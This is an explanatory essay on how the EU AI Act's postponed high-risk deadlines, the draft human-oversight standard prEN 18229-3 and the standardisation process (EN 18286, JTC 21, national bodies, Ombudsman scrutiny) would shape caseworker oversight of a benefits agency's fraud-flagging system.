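The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. Systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as benefits, credit scoring and recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, have until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the EU postponed the rules because both the technical standards and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were late.

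According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the oversight standard is delayed again, providers will have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

Systems already on the market get a longer grace period. The Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before that date. Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027. It could go on selling the same system to other banks for years without meeting Article 14, provided that it doesn't significantly change the design. This rewards companies for launching early and for not improving the overseer's screen afterwards. The recital on the grace period leaves open whether retraining a model on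 new data each year changes its design.

Under Article 111(2) of the Act, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. The benefits agency could therefore keep its present model unchanged for almost four more years before the Act requires anyone to oversee it.

### From Article 14 to a draft standard

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Its subject narrowed as JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies, worked on it. AESIA's guide of December 2025 listed human oversight with logging and transparency in part 1 of the prEN 18229 series. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered a part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By summer 2026, part 3 covered only oversight.

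DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). BSI, its British counterpart, had received four comments early in the enquiry (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*). The standards bodies do not appear to have published the result, so the final text may differ from the draft.

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes only the table of contents for free. The clause titles show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict it is, how it defines its terms, or which clauses contain requirements and which only advice. The table below matches the titles to Article 14 by subject. The draft's annex has an official correspondence table, which may match them differently.

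| Article 14 of the AI Act | Clauses of prEN 18229-3, by title | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Effective oversight during use | 5.1 Objectives; 5.3 Human oversight measure categories | Caseworkers review flags before a payment changes |
| (2) Prevent or minimise remaining risks | 5.2.1 Identification of risk scenarios; 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | An employer reports March twice, and the payment run is in ten days |
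| (3) Measures by provider or deployer | 5.2.3 Selection and documentation of measures; 5.4 Deployer-implemented oversight measures | The screen comes from the provider, the second reviewer from the agency |
| (4)(a) Understand and monitor | 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention; 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring; 5.6.2 Training material | A warning when flags pile up for one employer |
| (4)(b) Stay aware of automation bias | 5.5.1 Awareness; 5.5.2 Testing | Claims with deliberately wrong flags |
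| (4)(c) Interpret the output | 5.6.1 Output interpretation support | The reason for the flag in words |
| (4)(d) Disregard, override or reverse | 5.7.2 Disregard; 5.7.3 Override; 5.7.4 Reverse | Restoring a payment after a wrong cut |
| (4)(e) Stop in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition | Payments continue without the model |
| (5) Two people for biometric matches | 5.8 Requirements for remote biometric identification | Not relevant |

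The draft has clauses whose titles cover reaction time, overload of the overseer, and what to do when a person cannot technically step in fast enough. Article 14 of the Act mentions none of these. The part on deployer measures also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk", which may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for the deployer to deal with. That would close a gap in Article 14(3).

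The clause "Testing for automation bias" could be the most valuable addition, since the Act requires only awareness. Its title leaves open important questions, such as who takes the test, how realistic it must be and what happens if people fail. The clause appears to be short, because the DIN contents list puts both clauses on automation bias and the start of the next subject on one page, while the clauses on biometric identification take up about two.

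Those biometric clauses include one on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other and one on the competence reviewers need. For other overseers, the contents list shows a clause on training material but none on competence.

### The draft standard at the benefits agency

What follows is an interpretation of the titles, with the benefits agency as the test case.

The provider would start with scenarios in which the system causes harm, such as a wrong cut after a duplicated month or an underpaid claim that nobody opens.

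Each scenario has its own reaction time, which is how long somebody has to act before the harm occurs. For the duplicated month, this time ends with the payment run. If the run takes place ten working days after the model selects the claims, three caseworkers, each limited to 18 files a day, can review at most 540. The agency has 560 files to review, including the random and planted ones, so 20 would remain unopened.

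What happens to those 20 claimants depends on the system's design. If it suspends flagged payments until somebody clears them, all 20 go without money, although about 14 did nothing wrong, assuming that all 20 claims were flagged and the usual 70% contain no error. If it pays unless somebody intervenes, the agency overpays about six people and may reclaim the money later. Most people would probably prefer the second design, but a provider who never considers overload may not notice the choice. The title "Overload and conflict" suggests that the draft would at least require providers to consider overload.

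Next the provider would select oversight measures from the three categories in the draft. Retrospective review, in which people check outputs afterwards, is the only realistic category for the 9,500 payments that the agency makes without opening a file. A full review would take nearly 3,200 hours, and a 10% sample about 317.

AESIA would be less comfortable with that. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who acts on every output before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who checks afterwards and can reverse the result. It usually recommends the former for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, because some effects on fundamental rights are hard to undo. In its example, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family and an official has to validate it. The draft standard has more pages on retrospective review than on either of the other two categories, so it may allow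 this form of oversight more readily than the Spanish guide does. Retrospective review seems defensible for payments that claimants asked for and received in full, but not for cuts, because a correction the following month does little to help a family that has missed its rent.

Alert-triggered intervention suits the duplicated month. The system could warn a supervisor when more than, say, ten flags concern the same employer. She could then phone the employer once, so caseworkers wouldn't have to carry out 40 separate investigations. Continuous monitoring, in which somebody watches the system as it runs, is less useful to an agency that selects claims in batches. It suits a lender that decides on loans every few seconds, because a fault there can affect hundreds of applicants before anyone would find it by checking a sample.

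To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether staff catch them. The provider would supply the mode, and the deploying agency would use it before launch and in training. AESIA wants it to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live operation could cause a real one. However, staff who know they are being tested read more carefully than they do at the end of a busy week. Planting test claims in the real queue gives a more realistic result but slightly raises the risk of a real error.

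The four intervention functions also mean different things in an office. The Act does not define them, but an ordinary reading would be:

- To *disregard* the output, the caseworker decides from the payslips and ignores the flag. The system should not ask her for a special justification.
- To *override* it, she replaces the output with her own. She marks the claim as correct, and the record of the duplicated month changes too, so that the model does not flag the claimant again next year.
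- To *reverse* it, she undoes something that has already happened. Restoring the payment is the easy part. If the agency has told the housing office about a suspected fraud, it has to take that back as well.
- To bring the system to a *safe state*, somebody switches off the model while the agency keeps working.

The safe state needs the most thought, because if stopping the model also stops the payments, 10,000 people go unpaid and whoever has the button will hesitate to press it. A better safe state pays every claim as submitted and selects 500 at random for a check. The agency would catch fewer errors that month. With an error rate of 6%, for example, 500 random files would contain about 30 errors, compared with 150 in the files that the model selects. If the provider includes that comparison in the manual, the person with the button knows roughly how many fewer errors the agency would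 catch after a stop.

### A good system in a badly run office

Suppose the provider has done all of this and the system is bought by the agency where caseworkers have thirty seconds per file.

| What the system allows | What happens in the office |
|---|---|
| The caseworker can open the payslips next to the tax record | She has no time to read them |
| She can override a flag with one click | Her supervisor has to agree first |
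| The training explains that most flags are wrong | Her manager counts finished cases |
| An operator can switch off the model | Nobody has told staff who may do it |

Article 14 requires a system that enables people to oversee it. This one does, so the provider has probably complied. The Polish employment service's software would also have met this requirement, since every adviser could change a profile, although few did. The AAI Institute's *Human Oversight* makes the general point that the technical features need people who are ready to act on them.

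The agency, however, probably breaches Article 26(2), because a caseworker who needs permission to disagree lacks authority. It is less certain whether allowing thirty seconds breaches the duty to give "the necessary support", and the agency would certainly cite its freedom to organise its own resources. The GDPR gives the claimants a firmer argument. Under the EU regulators' reading of Article 22, these decisions are solely automated, so the agency needs a statute that authorises them, however good the software is.

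An inspector would probably also struggle to find out whether the caseworkers' oversight works. The provider has to document its system before selling it, so the inspector can read what the screen does. To check how the agency uses the system, the inspector has logs that may go back only six months and may not record how long a file was open. Even a complete log yields only an override rate, which does not show whether the caseworkers corrected the right flags. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the agency to measure that.

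The draft standard will fill at most a small part of this gap. BSI says it is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider that follows the finished standard could gain a presumption that its system meets Article 14, but that presumption would not cover a customer's staffing. A test for automation bias in the provider's laboratory would show only that the screen works for the participants, who presumably had enough time.

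The draft could reach the agency indirectly through the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow and which have their own clause in the draft's contents list. A provider could use them to prescribe a minimum review time, a maximum number of files per day and a yearly test with planted claims. An agency that ignored them would then be breaking the Act. Providers have a commercial reason to avoid such rules, because most agencies buy these systems to save hours and a competitor might require less. An agency that builds its own model writes its own instructions.

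## How do national governments shape European standards on AI oversight and ethics?

National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain, appoint the experts and cast the votes in JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. National governments have no vote there and depend on these bodies. Governments have a more direct say before drafting starts, when the European Commission requests a standard, and again at the end, when a state can object to the finished standard. They can also pass national rules on how their own authorities use AI, which the standards hardly cover.

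EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is the only one to have completed the procedure so far. It failed its first vote among the national bodies in January 2026 and passed a second one in June. In October it became the first AI Act standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
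| Standardisation request | The Commission, after a vote by member states' officials | 2023, with a new version in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Agreed on 14 October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | Closed in January 2026; failed |
| Work on the comments | The working group | A five-day meeting in London in March |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed on 11 June |
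| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | 14 October 2026 |

In the request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC which legal requirements the standards should cover. Under the EU's Standardisation Regulation of 2012, the Commission must put any such request to a committee of officials from the member states before issuing it. The AI request covers ten subjects, including human oversight.

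People who want to help draft the standards apply through their national standards body. Seven European Commission officials also attend as observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

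During the public enquiry, anyone from a member country may comment, even without belonging to the standards body. The national bodies then vote. To pass under the CEN-CENELEC rules, a draft needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and those members' countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. If the bodies of the 27 EU countries voted and only Germany, France and Italy were against, the draft would fail, because the 24 countries in favour have only a little over half of the population.

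EN 18286 unexpectedly failed both tests, even though the working group had agreed on the text unanimously, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had reported. The 2026 issue reported 1,288 comments from the enquiry. Working group experts choose to spend months on one text, while a national body hears from many others before it votes, so the two can easily disagree.

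The formal vote in June went better, according to the stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). All 34 national members must then adopt the standard nationally without changing it.

The Commission checks whether a standard matches the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation of EN 18286 took effect exactly a year after the working group had agreed on its draft (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's overview, the resulting presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates in claiming that "This standard changes everything". If the benefits agency's supplier follows EN 18286, inspectors will presume that it has proper procedures for things like testing and reporting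 incidents. The separate draft standard on human oversight covers whether a caseworker can override a flag.

### Skipping the second vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and if a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. Two weeks earlier, the boards had stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards were through their enquiries.

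EN 18286 could not use the shortcut because it had failed its enquiry. For standards that do use it, the shortcut gives countries that want changes a reason to vote no in the enquiry. Suppose the Dutch body likes the draft on human oversight but wants a clause on how long a review should take. Under the normal procedure, it can vote yes in the enquiry and submit the clause as a comment. The working group has to deal with the comment, and the Dutch body can still vote no at the end if it dislikes the result. Under the shortcut, a yes vote may lead straight to publication, and JTC 21 considers the comment only for the next version.

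Some experts in JTC 21 had concerns about the decisions, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. CEN and CENELEC correctly answered that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, but this does not restore the second vote.

The Commission supported the measures. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, its representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. They also announced that the Commission would assess each requested standard before its public enquiry instead of at the end. This should prevent a finished standard from failing at the last step. It probably makes drafts harder to change, because a working group that has just satisfied the Commission will hesitate to reopen the text for one country.

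On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Standardisation Regulation. It wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Deadlines would be binding, Eunews reports in *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Commission could also turn to other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomed the proposal because it would make the system more accessible to open-source communities (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). National governments have more reason to be careful, because CEN and CENELEC vote by country and another organisation may give its votes to companies or individuals.

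### Where a state can act

National standards bodies such as DIN and its French counterpart AFNOR are associations rather than government departments, and their committees bring together companies, researchers, public authorities and others. A ministry can send officials, pay for experts and try to persuade the rest of the national committee. The Commission says it has repeatedly urged national authorities to take part in JTC 21, but some countries barely participate. The Copenhagen meeting had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, so at least a dozen of the 34 members seem to have had nobody present.

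A government that loses in the committee can formally object. Under Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation, any member state or the European Parliament can tell the Commission that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

A state can successfully object to a standard only if the standard falls short of the law. If the oversight standard allowed a one-way override like the one in Spain's VioGén system, a state could argue that it contradicts Article 14 of the AI Act. But a state would have a weak case against a standard that omits review time, because Article 14 doesn't mention time either.

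Through the Council of the EU, national governments write the law on which the standards depend. In 2026, for example, the Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates for the duties on high-risk systems to start. The Commission had wanted those duties to start only once standards and other support were available, which would have let delays in the standards committee postpone them.

Governments would also have a vote if the Commission gave up on a standard and wrote "common specifications" instead. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this through a procedure that involves a committee of member states, and the specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

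#### National rules beyond the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation meant to create a single market, so member states may not add their own requirements for AI systems unless the Act allows it. For example, the Dutch parliament could not ban the sale of benefits software that shows caseworkers a score before they have read the file. A French supplier whose system met Article 14 would be entitled to sell it in the Netherlands.

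The Act is looser about the people who use the systems:

- Article 2(11) lets states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when their employers use AI.
- Articles 5 and 26 let them restrict remote biometric identification further.
- Article 26(3) leaves other duties of deployers under national law in place.

Parliaments can also set safeguards when they authorise solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Finnish rule that an authority must name the people responsible for its automated decisions is one such safeguard, since it regulates how authorities act rather than suppliers' products.

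A Dutch law requiring benefits agencies to spend enough time on each selected file, and banning targets for the number of cases finished, would therefore probably be compatible with the AI Act. An agency could also get the two-stage screen without a law by requiring it when it buys the software.

European standards are unlikely to settle these matters for the states. The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. The Commission does not apply this criterion rigidly, since the draft of EN 18286 had a clause on competence and Article 17 is about how a provider runs its organisation. Article 14, however, is about how a system is designed. A clause in the oversight standard that gave every caseworker twenty minutes would concern resources,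 so the Commission would have grounds to refuse it. Governments that want such a rule will have to make it themselves.

### What individual countries have done

National positions are difficult to compare because most of them are not public. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the bodies involved, and participants may not reveal who said what in a meeting without consent. Outsiders therefore cannot check which countries voted against EN 18286 in January or what changes they wanted. The public record consists of roadmaps, national specifications and the roles that countries take on.

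Germany has planned its standards work the most openly. In 2020, DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE drew up a standardisation roadmap for AI for the economics ministry. The second edition, from December 2022, identified 116 needs for standards. One of its main topics was "sociotechnical systems", meaning how people, organisations and software work together; a caseworker working under time pressure is one example. A roadmap helps a country raise subjects early, while a committee is still deciding what to work on, but it does not commit anyone in the other 33 countries.

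Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, published national specifications on AI ethics and on decision support, so it had text on the role of a human decision-maker before JTC 21 had any. It also runs the committee's secretariat, which prepares meetings and circulates documents. The secretariat is supposed to be neutral and has no extra vote, but it learns about upcoming work early.

The French standards body, AFNOR, has been developing EU-funded training material for current and future members of JTC 21, and has asked experts what obstacles they had met. If the Commission is right that the delays come from a lack of expertise, this work may matter more than another position paper.

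The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its standards body, BSI, remains a member of CEN and CENELEC. BSI opened the oversight draft to British comments, and the working group on EN 18286 met in London to go through the 1,288 comments. Like every other member, BSI must adopt the finished standards. But the UK government has no seat in the Council and cannot object formally. A 2022 amendment to the Standardisation Regulation also reserves the main decisions on requested standards for national standards bodies, defined as those that member states have notified. As worded, this lets BSI influence the text but not decide on it. The result still matters to British companies, which must comply with the AI Act to sell high-risk systems in the EU.

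In its 2020 answer to Middendorp, the Dutch cabinet hoped for international standards that respect European values, but the Commission later decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, could not serve for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and its overall purpose differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 looks at risk mainly from the organisation's perspective, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. That decision led to EN 18286. Dutch experts have since worked on the European texts, and JTC 21 held a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 on the drafts about bias and data quality. The most detailed Dutch account of what a reviewer needs is still the data protection authority's 2025 guidance, which concerns the GDPR. The guidance reached other governments through the Council, where Spain cited it as a model, rather than through a standards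 committee.

Sweden's concern is trade. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from its National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), examined a Commission plan to extend common specifications to more EU laws. The board considered the copyright questions unresolved and feared fragmentation if the EU adopted the specifications before reforming the standards system. A country that exports a lot has good reason to prefer standards that resemble international ones. That preference can conflict with wanting stronger European rules on human oversight, and the Dutch cabinet expressed both in the same letter.

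### A standard for AI ethicists

JTC 21 also works on ethics. Its draft prEN 18274 sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes that professional AI ethicists should have, including a good understanding of European values and fundamental rights. The public enquiry ran from September to December 2025, and the national bodies approved the draft with comments, so they found it easier to accept than the draft on quality management.

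prEN 18274 has a different legal status from EN 18286. Following it would give no presumption of conformity, because ethicists are not among the ten subjects of the Commission's request and the AI Act does not require anyone to employ one. It could still spread through job advertisements, training courses and public tenders. The benefits agency, for example, might ask its supplier to have an ethicist who meets the standard, much as customers ask for certified accountants.

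The comparison with accountants also shows a weakness. An accountant applies rules that others have made, and another accountant can check the sums. An ethicist at the agency would have to judge whether it is acceptable for the model to select single parents for checks four times as often as others, and two competent ethicists could disagree about that without either being mistaken. The standard can ensure that the ethicist understands indirect discrimination, has read the relevant rights and consults claimants, but it cannot give the ethicist authority to stop the system, so the agency is free to ignore the ethicist's advice.

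It is odd to standardise "attitudes", but there is a precedent in the debate about oversight, where the EDPS wants reviewers to have "fitting intentions". An examiner can test knowledge, but candidates can easily fake an attitude in an exam. Attitudes show only at work, for instance when an ethicist has to tell a manager that a profitable model should be withdrawn.

JTC 21 has several related projects, including guidance on improving organisations' skills in AI ethics, tools for handling ethical issues during a system's life, and assessing the impact on fundamental rights. Most of this guidance is about process, and the committee seems to have been fairly cautious about specifying which outcomes are ethical.

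### Can a committee decide what "meaningful" means?

Strictly speaking, a European standard cannot settle what "meaningful" human oversight means in law. The term belongs to data protection law, where it appears in the guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR and in the British statute of 2025, while the AI Act uses "effectively". A harmonised standard on human oversight creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 14 of the AI Act, so a court deciding whether a caseworker really took a decision will apply the GDPR, regardless of what JTC 21 has written.

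Engineers and buyers will still treat the standard as the practical definition of human oversight, because it has clauses they can check off. Some of those clauses can cover technical details that a laboratory can test, such as whether the screen shows the source of a figure, how many clicks an override takes, and how quickly the system stops.

The pass mark in a test for automation bias is harder to set. Suppose the model wrongly flags 350 of the 500 selected claims, and the standard requires reviewers to catch 60% of wrong flags in a test. If the agency's caseworkers also caught 60%, 140 people would wrongly lose money. If the standard required 80% and the caseworkers matched it, 70 people would. Psychologists can estimate how many wrong flags reviewers catch with a given screen and how much a better screen would cost. They have no professional method for deciding whether 140 wrong cuts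 are acceptable, because that depends on how a society weighs a family's rent against an overpayment.

The Commission's checklist for standards contains criteria that conflict over whether to set a numerical pass mark for "effective" oversight. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, which favours a fixed number. But a standard should also avoid interpreting the law, and a pass mark looks very much like an interpretation. Committees can avoid this conflict by requiring each provider to choose, justify and document a target. That would be easy to agree on but hard to enforce, because a provider could choose 40% and justify it well.

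The draft of EN 18286 addressed a similar problem by placing the procedure for consulting people about their fundamental rights in an annex marked "informative". In a standard, this means the procedure is advice and not a requirement, so claimants might not be consulted.

It would be better if JTC 21 defined only the test, and a parliament, or a minister answerable to one, set the pass mark. The standard could specify how to run a test with planted wrong flags, how many files it needs and how to report the result. The pass mark could then be different for benefits, where a wrong cut hurts most, and for a shop's loan checks. A pass mark for a state's own authorities would probably fall within what the AI Act leaves to the states. This is less certain for private lenders.

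### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the AI standards, and that the Commission lets private bodies write rules with legal effect without the openness that lawmaking requires. Its legal argument rests on two Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

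The organisation asked for the same rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups. The public would learn who employs the experts and which clients the consultants represent, and could read the minutes and working papers.

The Commission refused almost all of this in its reply. The expert group rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the expertise. Companies are also the main users of the standards. In the Commission's view, the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, because a draft has no legal effect before the Commission cites the standard. The Commission added that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it does not hold the lists of affiliations. The committee's internal platform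 lists each expert only with the national body that appointed them.

The point about conflicts of interest is convincing, but it addresses only part of the request. The Commission could keep industry experts involved and still have their employers' names published. It also defended the secrecy about membership by citing a survey of the members, which is odd. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 people eligible had answered, and there is no guarantee that they are representative. In the worst case, 74 of the 146 came from these groups and all 49 who did not answer worked for companies, which would make the share 38%. The true share is probably between that and the survey's figure. Counting experts also ignores how many hours each can spend, which favours those whose employers pay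 for their time.

Trade unions have tried to reduce the imbalance from the inside. In January 2023, ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, started a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC chairs it, and ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, recently joined as co-chair. The group ran the survey, has proposed measures to the committee and publishes the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. For many outsiders, the newsletter is the only way to learn that a draft exists before its enquiry opens. ANEC has experts in every working group and has produced a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

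These organisations have some power. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. But their funding is modest. EU grants to ETUC for work on all kinds of standards average €366,000 a year, which might pay for four full-time specialists. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of skills.

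Access to finished standards is improving faster than access to the drafting process. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, summarised a March 2026 hearing at which a Commission official said that, according to the Court, standards should be public, free and accessible (EESC, 2026). In *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), the two bodies accepted the idea of free reading access but insisted on their copyright, since they and their members get part of their income from selling standards. The October 2026 proposal would put free access into law through dedicated repositories. None of this helps people who want to comment on a draft while it can still change, since DIN, for one, sells its drafts too.

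Several checks apply to the private standards bodies, including the Commission's observers, its review before citation and the states' right to object. The enquiry can also be a check, as it was for EN 18286, when the national bodies rejected a text that the experts had all accepted. Apart from the enquiry, these checks test a standard only against the law. The Commission states that it may not interfere with the technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. Where the law uses a term as vague as "effectively", many different standards would meet it, and the committee still chooses among them.

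The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also saw a gap in the case law. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president, she noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had not taken a position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked whether the Commission had any legal means of demanding more openness.

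The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

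The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. Its proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation would impose transparency duties on the standards bodies, but the Parliament and the Council have only begun to examine it. JTC 21 will probably finish the standard on human oversight under the current rules.
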